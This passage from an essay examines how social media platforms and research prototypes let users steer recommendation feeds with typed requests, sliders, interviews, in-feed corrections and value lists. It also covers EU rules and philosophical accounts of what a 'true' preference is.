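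Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces a post by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that helps explain the limit. Instagram represents posts as embeddings, and language models can now describe a cluster of similar posts in ordinary words, so a user can read the descriptions and choose among them. "Men's fashion" describes such a cluster, but "people I follow" describes a relationship between the user and an account, and the posts may have nothing else in common.

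But Instagram already offers a separate feed of the accounts each person follows, so it could send anyone who types this request to that feed instead of showing an error. Mosseri says the company is working on requests for people, moods and types of content, so some of the limits may be temporary.

Following an account was a kind of request, and Instagram head Mosseri admits that as recommendations took over the main feed, this tool "quietly stopped working". He says this happened because people had moved their personal moments to stories and private messages, which left too few interesting posts from friends. Many users evidently want the tool back. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that the most popular comments under another of his posts asked Instagram to show people the accounts they follow. People who comment on his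 posts aren't typical users, but theirs is one of the rare requests that a computer can check exactly.

In January 2026, an Engadget reporter asked Instagram for fewer "ads" and got an error, but Instagram accepted "sponsored content" (*Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*). Meta would presumably have blocked both phrases if it wanted to block complaints about advertising, so the error looks more like a failed search through a list of topics. Instagram also let the reporter ask for less "AI", but the reporter expected this to affect videos about AI, not videos made with it. Instagram may therefore accept a phrase without acting on it in the sense the user intended.

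Hanna's original request would probably lose half its meaning in such a box. The panel would record more history and less politics, but not "long", because it isn't a topic. Anger, which she left out but might add if she thought about it longer, isn't a topic either. She could easily believe the panel had accepted everything.

Some of Meta's older controls cover wishes that users can't express in the topic panel. Meta's *User Control* (2026) lists a chronological feed of followed accounts, a 30-day break from suggested posts, and a filter that hides suggested posts with chosen words in their captions. Another setting, for recommended political content, covers governments, elections and some social issues, so it would remove recommended explainers about the local election along with the quarrels. Hanna could get more control by combining several of these tools than by typing a sentence, if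 she knew where to find them.

### Sliders and prompts on X and YouTube

Social Media Today reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, promised that by "November or certainly December" users would be able to adjust their feed by asking Grok, the company's chatbot. X released a narrower set of features in April 2026. According to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026), paying users on iPhones and iPads could add separate timelines from a list of more than 75 topics, and a new tool let users snooze a topic such as politics in the main feed.

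X said that its filters worked even better for topics a user already engaged with. This makes sense because the system has more evidence about those tastes, but it favours people who want more of the same over someone who wants to get into jazz and has no history of listening to it.

X has also built prototypes of something closer to Musk's promise. Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) describes one in which a user types a prompt and Grok turns it into a set of sliders. Each slider shows the percentage share of a topic, such as science or sport, which the user can then adjust. Nikita Bier, who runs product development at X, said it was unclear whether toggles could express people's preferences for a feed at all.

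Sliders do help with proportion, which is hard to put into words. Suppose, as before, that 30 of every 100 videos in Hanna's feed are about politics and 28 of those are quarrels. She would like 6 political videos, mostly about the election. If she moves the politics slider to 6% and the mixture within politics stays the same, she will get the amount of politics she wanted, but between 5 and 6 of every 100 videos will be quarrels and fewer than 1 in 200 will be about the election. The typed prompt could have told the system which kind of politics she wanted, but the system loses that information if it keeps only the percentages.

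YouTube has tested Your Custom Feed, a feature that lets people type what they want more or less of. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes this feature, along with TikTok's content category sliders and option to reset the main feed. A reset removes the influence of a year of quarrels, but also everything the system had learned about Hanna's other tastes.

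### How could a user tell whether it worked?

The labels on Instagram and Threads improve on the "Not interested" button because they show which request led to a post. They also help users spot mistakes. After the Engadget reporter added "snowboarding" in January, the first clip in the video feed carried that label but showed freestyle skiing. Without the label, the reporter would have had no reason to connect the clip with the request.

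A label appears only on something the user can see, so Hanna can't learn from labels how many quarrels the system kept out. Labels are also weak evidence of what the system added, because some of the labelled videos might have reached her anyway.

She could count the quarrels she sees in the week before her request and the week after. Suppose the count fell from 12 to 7. The drop might have another cause, such as parliament going into recess, so somebody would have to compare her with similar people who made no request. If their quarrels fell from 12 to 8 over the same two weeks, the request prevented only 1 of the 8 she would otherwise have seen, or about 12%. One person's count varies a lot from week to week, so the comparison would need many people in each group.

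Outsiders can make such a comparison with volunteers who share their data, or with test accounts. Test accounts are easier to control, because researchers can give two of them the same viewing history and send a request from only one. But a program operating an account may not behave much like Hanna, and the platform may respond differently to a history built in an afternoon than to one built over years.

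A company can run the test much more easily by switching off the effect of requests for randomly chosen users. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test at Meta. Their results are the best evidence that requests on Instagram have an effect, although they counted a single matching video on the same day as a success.

Asking users whether they feel in control wouldn't show whether a platform acts on their requests, because a control could make people feel better without changing their feed. Social Media Today argues that reassurance is the main value of these tools, since few people will use them consistently. It later wrote that Instagram's version "seems more about the illusion of control than actual agency". These are opinions, and the outlet had no figures on how many people use the feature.

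The research described earlier offers a little evidence against a pure placebo effect. When Xu and colleagues let people give reasons for disliking a post but left the ranking alone, dislikes didn't fall significantly. But people might feel more in control and still press "dislike" as often. The Letterboxd study can't settle this either, because it compared a working request box with filters, not with a box that did nothing. A better study would give some participants a dummy box, ask everyone how much control they felt, and then check whether those with the dummy noticed that it did nothing.

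### Why a company might honour a request, or not

Mosseri says that giving people more say is in Instagram's business interest. He thinks people are uneasy about social media partly because they feel they have no part in shaping the experience. If so, a working request box could keep users who would otherwise leave, including the heavy users who quit without warning in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

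Platforms can profit from requests in other ways. X includes its custom timelines in a paid subscription, which gives it a reason to make them good enough to pay for. A company could also use requests to sell advertising based on interests that users haven't yet shown in their behaviour, though Meta's announcements don't describe this use.

The main argument against honouring requests is that people may spend less time on the app. On Instagram, as reported earlier, people liked videos that matched their declared interests more often than other recommendations, by 1.65 percentage points, but spent 10% less time on each. X's published weights allow a rough estimate of how these differences might affect a video's ranking score, although the figures come from different companies. At 0.5 for a like, the extra likes add about 0.008 to a video's average score. At 0.004 for a second of viewing, the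 lost time subtracts 0.004 if people normally watch for 10 seconds and 0.012 if they normally watch for 30. The two effects cancel out at about 21 seconds, so a system with only these two weights would score the videos people asked for higher than others only if normal viewing time were shorter than that.

If few people make requests, the feature will neither help nor hurt the company much. Suppose 2% of users make requests and spend 10% less time on the app as a result. If those users previously spent an average amount of time on it, total time falls by only 0.2%. A platform could easily accept that loss, but it would also have little reason to spend much money improving the feature.

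People may care about steering their recommendations but rarely use the control because they haven't found it, or because they tried it and saw no difference. Instagram's prototypes from June 2026 make the control easier to find, with a menu that appears when the user pulls down the feed and buttons beneath each video, but they wouldn't make requests more effective. Low use would be stronger evidence that people prefer to leave things to the algorithm if everyone could see the control and requests had a noticeable effect.

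Dear Algo requests expire after three days, which Meta explains by saying the feature is for passing interests. Social Media Today suspects that Meta would rather have people rely on its own recommendations, which keep them engaged for longer. Both explanations fit the limit equally well. But Meta set no such limit on Instagram or Facebook, where people spend far more time, so the suspicion is a weak explanation of the company's policy as a whole.

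### What European law requires

Two articles of the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act deal directly with recommenders. Article 27 applies to online platforms except those run by the smallest companies. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender and any options users have to change or influence them. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several options for ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app where the ordering happens.

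Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one option for each of their recommenders that doesn't rely on profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests or behaviour. These platforms, which include Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated as very large by the European Commission. A chronological feed of followed accounts is the obvious way to comply.

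The law therefore gives Hanna a stronger right to switch off a feed based on her behaviour than to correct it. If she lived in the EU, she could insist on a feed without profiling. That feed would have no quarrels picked for her because she used to watch them, but it would probably also have no long history videos, unless she followed somebody who made them. Neither article obliges a platform to accept requests in ordinary language, or says how much weight a request must have. Article 27 would entitle her to an explanation of the main criteria, but not to the number that determines how many places "less politics" moves a quarrel down.

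## How can a system find out what the user meant?

Even a platform that gave Hanna's request full weight would have only six words to work from. It could learn more by interviewing her before it builds the feed, letting her correct the feed as she reads, offering her a list of values to choose from, or asking her days later whether she was glad to have seen something. The table shows what the platform might learn about Hanna from each method and what she would have to do.

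| Method | What it might reveal | What Hanna would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | She still wants election news | Answer about six to nine questions |
| Correction while reading | She cares more about the presenter's voice than the length | React to videos and check how the system explains her reactions |
| List of values | Anger bothers her on any subject | Find the right names in the list |
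| Rating days later | She was glad of a documentary she nearly skipped | Remember the video and answer a question about it |

### Asking before building the feed

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced GATE, a general method in which a language model asks people open questions to find out what they want. It reports early evidence that this sometimes captures preferences more accurately and with less effort than having people label examples or write a prompt. Popowski and colleagues have since built an interview of this kind for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create custom feeds.

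The user first describes a feed in their own words. GPT-5 then interviews them in three stages:

- Purpose: what they want to get out of the feed, and how they want to feel while using it.
- Topic: which neighbouring subjects belong in the feed, and which would spoil it.
- Quality: what makes a post good or bad, such as its tone, its depth or whether it gives facts or opinions.

The model generates one question at a time, with a target of two or three per stage. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. A separate prompt checks whether the answers cover the stage's goals, and if they do, the next stage begins.

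Some of the questions were simple. One participant had asked for news about "my community", and when the interviewer asked which city or region that was, the participant said northeast Ohio. The participant knew this but hadn't thought to write it, and the feed built from the first description contained weather alerts for other places. If the interviewer asked Hanna how she wanted to feel while using her feed, she might mention the anger she left out of her request.

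After the interview, the model writes a specification of how to score each kind of post. The best kinds get 0.8 to 1, weaker ones get less, and posts to avoid get 0. The user can correct the specification before the system builds the feed.

The ranking first uses a broad list of relevant subjects to discard posts unrelated to the feed, then scores the rest against the full specification. When Popowski and colleagues tried combining the two steps, posts on unwanted subjects got high scores for their other qualities. In Hanna's case, a calm, beautifully filmed hour-long video about a party leader could have scored well on everything except its subject.

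The scores don't depend on likes, authors or how recent a post is, so the system couldn't learn from Hanna's viewing history that she prefers short videos after a late shift. It also can't give her a particular mixture of posts, because it scores each one separately.

### What 400 people thought of their feeds

Popowski and colleagues tested the interview on 400 Americans. Everyone first described a feed. Half then did the interview, while the others wrote a second description after reading instructions to consider the same things, including the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel, and what to avoid. Each participant then saw the feeds from their first and second attempts side by side, in random order.

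| | After an interview | After written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the feed from their first description | 29% | 28% |

The preference for the interview feeds is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), while the written instructions brought no clear gain (p = 0.53). The direct comparison between the two groups is less decisive (p = 0.028). Reminding people what to think about evidently wasn't enough. Some who got only the instructions said they couldn't tell their two feeds apart, and others hadn't known what to write.

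Participants also rated the top 20 posts in each feed. They liked 56% and disliked 22% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds from their first descriptions. That is about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post in a feed of 20, a modest improvement for the effort of an interview.

The interview also seems to have made people harder to please, since those who did it rated the posts from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that having to say exactly what they wanted raised people's standards. If so, an interview could improve Hanna's feed and still leave her less satisfied than she would have been with a worse feed and no interview.

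The interview took longer than writing a second description, but participants didn't report more mental effort. They felt slightly less frustrated and more successful, although some complained that the interviewer replied slowly.

The experiment took place in a single session, so it can't show whether people still liked their feeds a week later. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it. The system chose from a small, fixed set of at most 20,000 posts, and a few participants got an empty feed because nothing matched.

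An earlier version of the interview had mixed results in a study of 102 people. Participants approved of 67% of the posts in the interview feeds and 60% of the posts in the feeds from first descriptions. But when those who had done the interview compared the two feeds as a whole, 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred the feed from their first description. One participant had asked for "more positive posts to enjoy my life", and the interview produced 170 words about the inner workings of high-fashion ateliers. The extra details diluted the original request, and this participant preferred the feed from the first description because it had more positive posts.

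Popowski and colleagues then changed the prompts and added the step in which users mark how important each answer is. The overall preference for the interview feeds was clearer in the later study, but the researchers had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the marks helped. Some participants in the larger study still found their interview feeds repetitive.

### How much of the specification came from the user?

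One participant first used 29 words to ask for unbiased, reliable news. The specification written after the interview was more than ten times as long. It favoured summaries of two to four sentences with one or two key facts, and it penalised capital letters, excessive emojis and long lists of statistics. The participant probably didn't state all of these preferences, though they may all be accurate.

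Two other examples show how the model adds to an answer. The interviewer asked a fan of the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners whether quick updates should be strictly neutral or could include some excitement. The fan answered "factual" and marked it essential. From that one word, the model wrote a rule to avoid opinion, hype and banter that contained no factual update. Another participant named four sports competitions and marked the answer as preferred, and the model wrote that the feed should entirely avoid posts about any other sport. That rule was stricter than the participant's answer, since they could have marked it "essential" but chose "preferred".

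Both participants liked the results. The first said the other feed had too many opinions, and the second said it was mostly about soccer. So a model can add something the user never said and still be right about what they want.

The model also influences what people say, because its questions include examples that participants often repeated, sometimes by copying and pasting. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people form some of their preferences during the interview and that suggestions help shape them. Hanna would find it easier to choose among three suggested tones than to think of one, but she might pick the least bad of the three when a fourth would have suited her better.

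Letting people correct the specification is a weak safeguard. In the earlier study, participants approved their specifications, but many then preferred the feed based on their own first description to the one based on the specification. People find it hard to read several hundred words about imaginary posts and notice which sentence will make the feed worse.

The experiment also lacks a comparison that would separate the user's contribution from the model's. The ranker apparently received people's own descriptions unedited, but after an interview it received a detailed scoring guide. A model could have expanded each first description into a similar guide without asking any questions. If people had liked the feeds ranked with those guides just as much, the improvement would have come from the guide, and the interview would have been unnecessary.

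### Correcting the feed while reading

Users who make corrections while reading can react to real posts instead of having to imagine them, as they would in an interview. But the system still has to infer what the user objected to, as it does with the "Not interested" button.

Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *Pilot*, studied this problem with a tool that puts controls inside a Bluesky feed. In the first of their two small studies, seven people used filters and weights for authors and keywords. They treated filters as firm rules and weights as preferences, and usually added an exclusion just after seeing a post they disliked. One participant who wanted less politics couldn't find keywords that covered it, and so lowered the priority of particular authors instead.

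In the second study, ten people tried three versions of the tool in a session of about 75 minutes. The simplest had buttons for rating how much they wanted posts like the one on screen. The middle version added filters, typed requests and a visible list of saved preferences. The fullest also labelled the topics in each post and explained why the post had appeared.

With the simplest version, seven of the ten participants saw the system infer the wrong reason for their reactions. One pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Another marked down a post because its source didn't seem credible, but the system treated this as a dislike of the subject.

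The topic labels helped because people could point to the part of a post they meant. One post had labels for both Elon Musk and podcasts, and a participant wanted more of one and less of the other. If the Black Death video had labels for its length, subject and presenter, Hanna could choose the presenter without having to describe that calm voice. But somebody would first have to create a label for the voice, and Pilot's labels covered topics and keywords.

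Four of the ten participants said that a version with fewer controls took more effort, mainly because mistakes were harder to correct. But the number who felt that the controls interfered with reading rose from one with the simplest version to three with the middle one and five with the fullest. One participant said that if a feed felt like work, they would close it and open Reddit.

With the fullest version, nine people still used the simple buttons, and only four typed a request. Most had already made the changes they wanted in other ways, and the session was short, so the low number doesn't mean they found typing requests useless.

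We can't tell from the study which version is best. Everyone tried the simplest one first, then half tried the middle one before the fullest, and the others did the reverse. Seven of the ten participants preferred whichever of those two they tried first. Goyal and colleagues also didn't measure the quality of the resulting feeds, and most participants worked or studied in science and technology.

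### Preference debt

Corrections are quick to make, but a system that stores them can collect dozens. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the work of maintaining saved reactions and rules that, taken together, no longer represent what the user wants.

Suppose Hanna sees a quarrel in February and adds a rule to hide posts about debates. In April, she hears about the plan to close her daughter's school and asks for more posts about it. Both requests are reasonable when she makes them, but when the council holds a public debate on the closure, the February rule hides posts about it. Hanna notices she is seeing little about the school and raises the weight of that topic. This has no effect, because the system removes the posts about the debate before it applies any weights.

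Participants in Pilot foresaw some of this. One expected the quick buttons to gradually "mess up" the feed, leaving the participant to repair it every few days. Another cleaned up the saved preferences before adding any, fearing that new ones would cause confusion. After finding that one filter matched no posts, this participant said that people who can't see what a filter does will keep adding more.

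Goyal and colleagues propose storing each saved preference with its origin, its age, the feed it applies to and its observed effect. The system could then point out contradictions and let temporary preferences expire. A useful notice for Hanna would be "Your rule about debates hid four posts about the school this week."

### Who keeps the feed up to date?

Somebody still has to act on such notices, and *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) left most of this work to users. The tool turns a typed description into a list of sources, a set of preferences and a ranking style, all of which the user can edit. A language model then scores each post from 0 to 10 and removes those that score 0.

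Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days. Fourteen of them were academics, who probably have more practice than most people at describing what they want to read. Even so, users struggled to put some wishes into words. One couldn't define posts that recommend a tool but aren't quite advertisements. Another found describing their sense of humour "pretty hard to do". Others could describe what they wanted but felt bad about writing it down, including one who wanted to see less about a war-like political conflict that other people had no choice but to live through.

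Participants fell into three groups. Four worked hard on their feeds and thought the results were worth the effort. Five were satisfied early and made few changes. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one. One problem was that the tool, Bonsai, accepted requests it couldn't carry out. For example, when a participant asked for posts from people nearby, Bonsai had no location data, so it looked for other posts that seemed relevant.

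El Malki and colleagues also had seven people judge posts from 14 of the feeds, and they rated 70% of the posts relevant to the instructions. Like RecBot's experts, these judges could check only whether a post matched the wording of the instructions. The feed's owner might have found a relevant post dull or enjoyed one the judges rejected.

Because Bonsai's feed followed their instructions, some users could like or reply to a post without worrying about how this would change what they saw next. A system that treats every reaction as a correction loses this advantage. If Hanna replies to a friend's angry post out of politeness, her reply shouldn't have to count as a request for more posts like it.

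*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, that is meant to take over more of the upkeep. Users save subjects they want to see more of or avoid. When the system is uncertain whether a video fits, it asks them as they watch. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it offers to save "video games" as a subject to avoid.

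Compass also acts without being asked. When fewer than 6% of recent videos match a subject the user wants, the extension opens a background tab, searches for suitable videos, and watches and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more like them. If this works too slowly, the extension inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos on subjects the user wants to avoid.

Eight people used Compass for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Seven others used a version without the prompts and had to open a separate page to change their preferences or restart the steering.

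| Average per person | With prompts and automatic steering | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made to saved preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos that fitted what they asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

In the first row, the seven people without prompts made one change in total, and one of them forgot the tool existed. The people with prompts made 92 changes, 73 of them directly in the feed. Asking at the right moment gets more answers than waiting for people to visit a settings page.

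It is less clear whether those answers improved the feed. With Compass, the share of suitable videos was high from the beginning and stayed about the same. If the accumulating corrections were responsible for the high share, we would expect it to have grown over time. Barua and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the automatic steering, which ran about 21 times per person with Compass and 6 times without it. Changing a preference can also broaden it, and more videos fit a broad preference than a narrow one. A better test would give both groups the same automatic steering and vary only the prompts.

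The groups did not differ significantly on subjects people wanted to avoid, which isn't surprising, since both versions removed matching videos. People using Compass felt more in control of their feeds. They also gave higher ratings for time well spent, but that difference could be due to chance.

A technical check of Compass gives a reason to doubt that longer specifications from a language model always bring a system closer to what the user meant. After the field study, participants judged whether 408 videos fitted preferences they had written. Using only the short name of the preference, the system ranked a video judged to fit above one judged not to fit in about 90% of pairs. When a language model first expanded the name into a list of topics, the figure fell to 84%. However, the participants saw only the name when they judged, which favours the short version.

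### Choosing from a list of values

Some people find it easier to recognise what they want in a list than to describe it. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers users 78 values, such as caring for others, which they can move up or down in their feed on X.

The researchers started with 145 values from six published lists. They dropped those that nobody could judge from a single post and merged those that usually appeared in the same posts. A language model labels each post as showing a value strongly, weakly or not at all. For the 12 values checked, the model's judgment of whether a value was present matched human ratings 81.2% of the time, ranging from 69% to 100% across values.

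Kolluri and colleagues interviewed twelve people who used the tool, and ran an experiment that gave 257 people either the whole library or a single published set of values. They report that people could express what they wanted more precisely with the whole library. This supports offering a long list, although people who choose their values precisely could still get a feed they are not glad to have seen.

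Values could help with the part of Hanna's request that topics miss. If she moved up a value such as civility, a calm report on the election could rise while an angry clip about football fell. But values are too general to express her interest in one particular school. They also can't control the mixture, because the researchers dropped "diversity of content" as a value.

A long list also lets people ask for everything. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead use the complete set of values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They chose a complete set because values conflict, so a feed that promotes one may have to give up some of another. Users say how much priority they give each value, and the system reorders their feed accordingly.

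Schwartz's values apply to life in general, so people can answer questions about them without knowing anything about ranking. But the answers are hard to apply to a feed. Hanna may care a lot about helping others and still not want charity appeals at eleven in the evening. Some people will also choose the values they admire over those they want to see on their phones, for the same reasons they ask for serious documentaries.

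### Asking again a few days later

Interviews, corrections and lists of values all collect opinions before or during use, so they would miss that Hanna was still thinking on Friday about a documentary she had nearly skipped on Tuesday. Forethought has proposed asking for ratings a few days later, which could catch such cases but hasn't been tested yet.

A system would have to ask about randomly selected items, because if Hanna chose which videos to rate, she would mostly remember the best and the worst. Each question should come with a picture and a short summary, since she may have seen several hundred videos after that one. If she still can't remember the video, she should answer "I don't remember", which is different from saying she regrets watching it.

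Answers would arrive slowly. Suppose Hanna is later glad she watched 70% of the history videos and 40% of the quarrels. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance threshold, the system would need about 40 ratings for each kind of video. At three questions a week, that would take around six months, and the election would be over by then. The system could learn faster by combining her answers with those of similar users, but its estimates would again depend on other people's preferences.

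Delayed ratings also cover only what the feed showed. To check an exclusion, the system could occasionally list three things it had left out and ask whether Hanna would have wanted any of them. She could learn about the school debate this way. The system shouldn't do this with subjects someone avoids because they are painful, such as babies after a miscarriage, since the list itself could hurt them.

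### What a good test would look like

Popowski and colleagues compared feeds directly, but only for one session. The studies of Bonsai and Compass lasted longer but involved only 15 people each. A better test would have people use the feeds in ordinary life for weeks, without knowing which method produced each feed.

To keep participants from guessing, everyone could write a first description and then do the interview. The researchers would build three feeds for each person: one from the first description, one from a language model's expansion of it, made without asking the person anything, and one from the interview. Each person would use each feed for three weeks, in random order. Since everyone would have done the same work, nobody could favour a feed because they had put more effort into it. If the interview made people more exacting, they would be more exacting about all three feeds.

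Researchers would mainly measure whether people, asked a few days later, were glad to have seen randomly chosen items from their feed. They would also record how often people returned and which posts they wished they had seen. Suppose the interview raised the share of items people were glad of from 50% to 56%, a gain the same size as the one Popowski and colleagues found in liked posts. The test would need about 1,080 ratings of each feed to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. At three ratings a week, each person would supply nine per feed, so the test would need roughly 120 people, plus extra because some would drop out or forget to answer.

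Corrections that people make while reading are harder to test blind, because people know when they have pressed a button. With participants' general consent, researchers could give everyone the same controls but apply the corrections immediately for some people and after three weeks for others. If the corrections help, the first group should be more satisfied with its feed during those three weeks.

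Language models could rank the posts in such a test, since their ranking is part of what the researchers are testing. But the models shouldn't write the requests, answer the interviewer or rate the results. A model playing Hanna would have to start from somebody's description of her, and the researchers want to find out what such a description leaves out.

Evaluations should include people who give up on a feed. Six of Bonsai's fifteen users abandoned or replaced the first feed they made, so averaging ratings only from those who kept theirs would have overstated how well the method worked.

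## Is there a true preference for a request to match?

Interviews, corrections and later ratings can show what Hanna wants only if she has a true preference to find. Philosophers and economists disagree about what a true preference could be, and some doubt that people have settled preferences before anyone asks. If they are right to doubt this, we can't judge how well a feed serves Hanna by whether it matches her true preference.

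### Six things a feed could follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six goals for an AI system that acts for one person. The paper is about AI in general, but for Hanna the six goals could lead to very different feeds.

| Goal | What the system would do | Hanna's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | No politics at all, and the longest history videos |
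| Expressed intentions | What she means | No quarrels, but still the election |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Short clips and quarrels |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | The debate about her daughter's school, which she hasn't heard about yet |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Perhaps nothing after eleven at night |
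| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | Perhaps a fair hearing for a party she dislikes |

Gabriel finds problems with all six. A system that does exactly what Hanna intends will still serve her badly if she formed that intention in ignorance. Her behaviour is a poor guide partly because people adapt their preferences to what is available. If she has never seen good local reporting in her feed, she may have stopped looking for it. For a feed to serve her interests, somebody has to decide what is good for her.

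Gabriel leans towards values, because a moral principle can combine several of the other goals. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to do as they wish unless they harm others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. Applied to Hanna's feed, the harm principle allows hour-long history videos, because they harm nobody, but it doesn't settle whether the feed should follow her words, her clicks or her second thoughts.

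### The desire she wants to win

At eleven in the evening, Hanna wants to watch a party quarrel. She also wants to watch the Black Death documentary, and she would like to act on that desire instead. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) bases an account of free will on wishes like this last one. In Frankfurt's terms, as summarised in Sider's teaching notes *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, and a second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

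Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who takes a drug but wishes his craving didn't move him. The addict can say, without contradicting himself, that he takes it against his will. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

On this view, Hanna's request could have an authority that her clicks lack. Her clicks show which desire she acted on, but "less politics" may express the desire she wanted to act on. A month of watching quarrels would then be no evidence against the request, just as the addict's drug-taking doesn't show that he is happy to be an addict.

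But many requests involve no such conflict. Someone who asks for jazz usually just likes jazz. Hanna is also something of a wanton about much of her feed, since she doesn't mind whether the clip on Roman roads or her sister's holiday pictures catches her eye first. The recommender still has to put one of them first, and Frankfurt's distinction doesn't help decide which.

It is also unclear why a desire about a desire should count for more. Suppose Hanna wants a love of documentaries to determine what she watches, mainly because her colleagues admire people who watch them. She might also wish she cared less about her colleagues' opinions, and she could have doubts about that higher-level desire too. A desire isn't more her own because it is at a higher level, and it seems to matter more whether she would still have it with better information and some thought.

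### What she would want if she knew more

This standard works well in simple cases, where the missing fact is easy to name and its effect on the person's wishes is easy to predict. For example, Hanna doesn't know that the council may close her daughter's school. If she knew, she would want to see the debate.

Full information is much harder to make sense of. To compare every feed she could have, Hanna would need to know what an evening with each is like, and she might have to spend that evening to find out. But after watching a thousand history videos, she would probably not want another, so her wishes then would be a poor guide for someone who has watched six.

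We could instead treat the well-informed Hanna as an adviser and ask what she would want the actual Hanna to watch. But the adviser's tastes come from thousands of hours of viewing, and she may now find the clip on Roman roads childish. Her tastes may also depend on the order in which she saw things. She might end up loving jazz if she heard it before opera, and opera if she heard that first. There could then be several fully informed Hannas who disagree, and more information wouldn't settle which of them to follow.

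Information doesn't necessarily improve people's aims either. Gabriel notes, following David Hume, that a person can reason well from all the facts and still want to harm herself or somebody else. He also points out that a system can't observe informed preferences. It has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences it does observe, so whoever designs the filter decides which of Hanna's wishes count as errors.

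A more modest version avoids most of these problems. The platform can tell Hanna about the school and ask whether she would like to follow the story, so it doesn't need a theory about what an all-knowing Hanna would say.

### Preferences made in the asking

Hanna may not have a preference until someone asks her for one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people build preferences out of their reasons and values. They draw on research that includes Lichtenstein and Slovic's work on constructed preference. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other, and then decides. The weighing depends on the situation and can leave some options unranked. Hanna might value the documentary for what she learns and the quarrel for giving her something to talk about at lunch, but she may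 not compare the two until she has to choose between them.

The way a choice is presented can change how much people say they value something. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others first received the mug, then said at which of the same prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. People seem to feel the loss of a mug more than they enjoy gaining one, but these figures don't show which of the two values is mistaken.

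A settings page could have a similar effect. If Hanna starts with an empty feed and chooses which subjects to add, she may sincerely think the local election isn't worth adding. If she starts with a full feed and chooses which subjects to remove, she may just as sincerely keep the election because she doesn't like to lose it.

A user's state when she answers could matter too. Infante and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch.

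People still have some preferences before anyone asks. Presumably every student in the mug experiment would have taken a thousand dollars instead of the mug. Similarly, Hanna disliked being shouted at before she wrote her request, and a feed full of shouting would go against that preference however the platform phrased its questions. But she may have no existing preference between six political videos in every hundred and eight. A request can match or miss her firm dislikes, but she forms her finer preferences as she answers.

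This changes how we should judge the interviews described earlier, whose suggestions shape some of people's answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that satisfying people's stated preferences doesn't show whether a system respects them or has shaped what they want. Hanna's approval of the finished feed is therefore better evidence if the questions left her room to disagree.

### Is there a rational Hanna underneath?

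Many economists who accept that choices depend on irrelevant details treat the resulting inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control, and treat that as her true preference. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They object that it means imagining a rational person with consistent preferences trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that there is no reason in psychology to believe in such a person.

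Infante and colleagues' main argument uses a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. Joe, an ordinary customer, takes the cream cake when it is at the front and the fruit when the fruit is there instead. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can take whichever is at the front without making an error, so removing Joe's mistakes needn't reveal a hidden preference for either.

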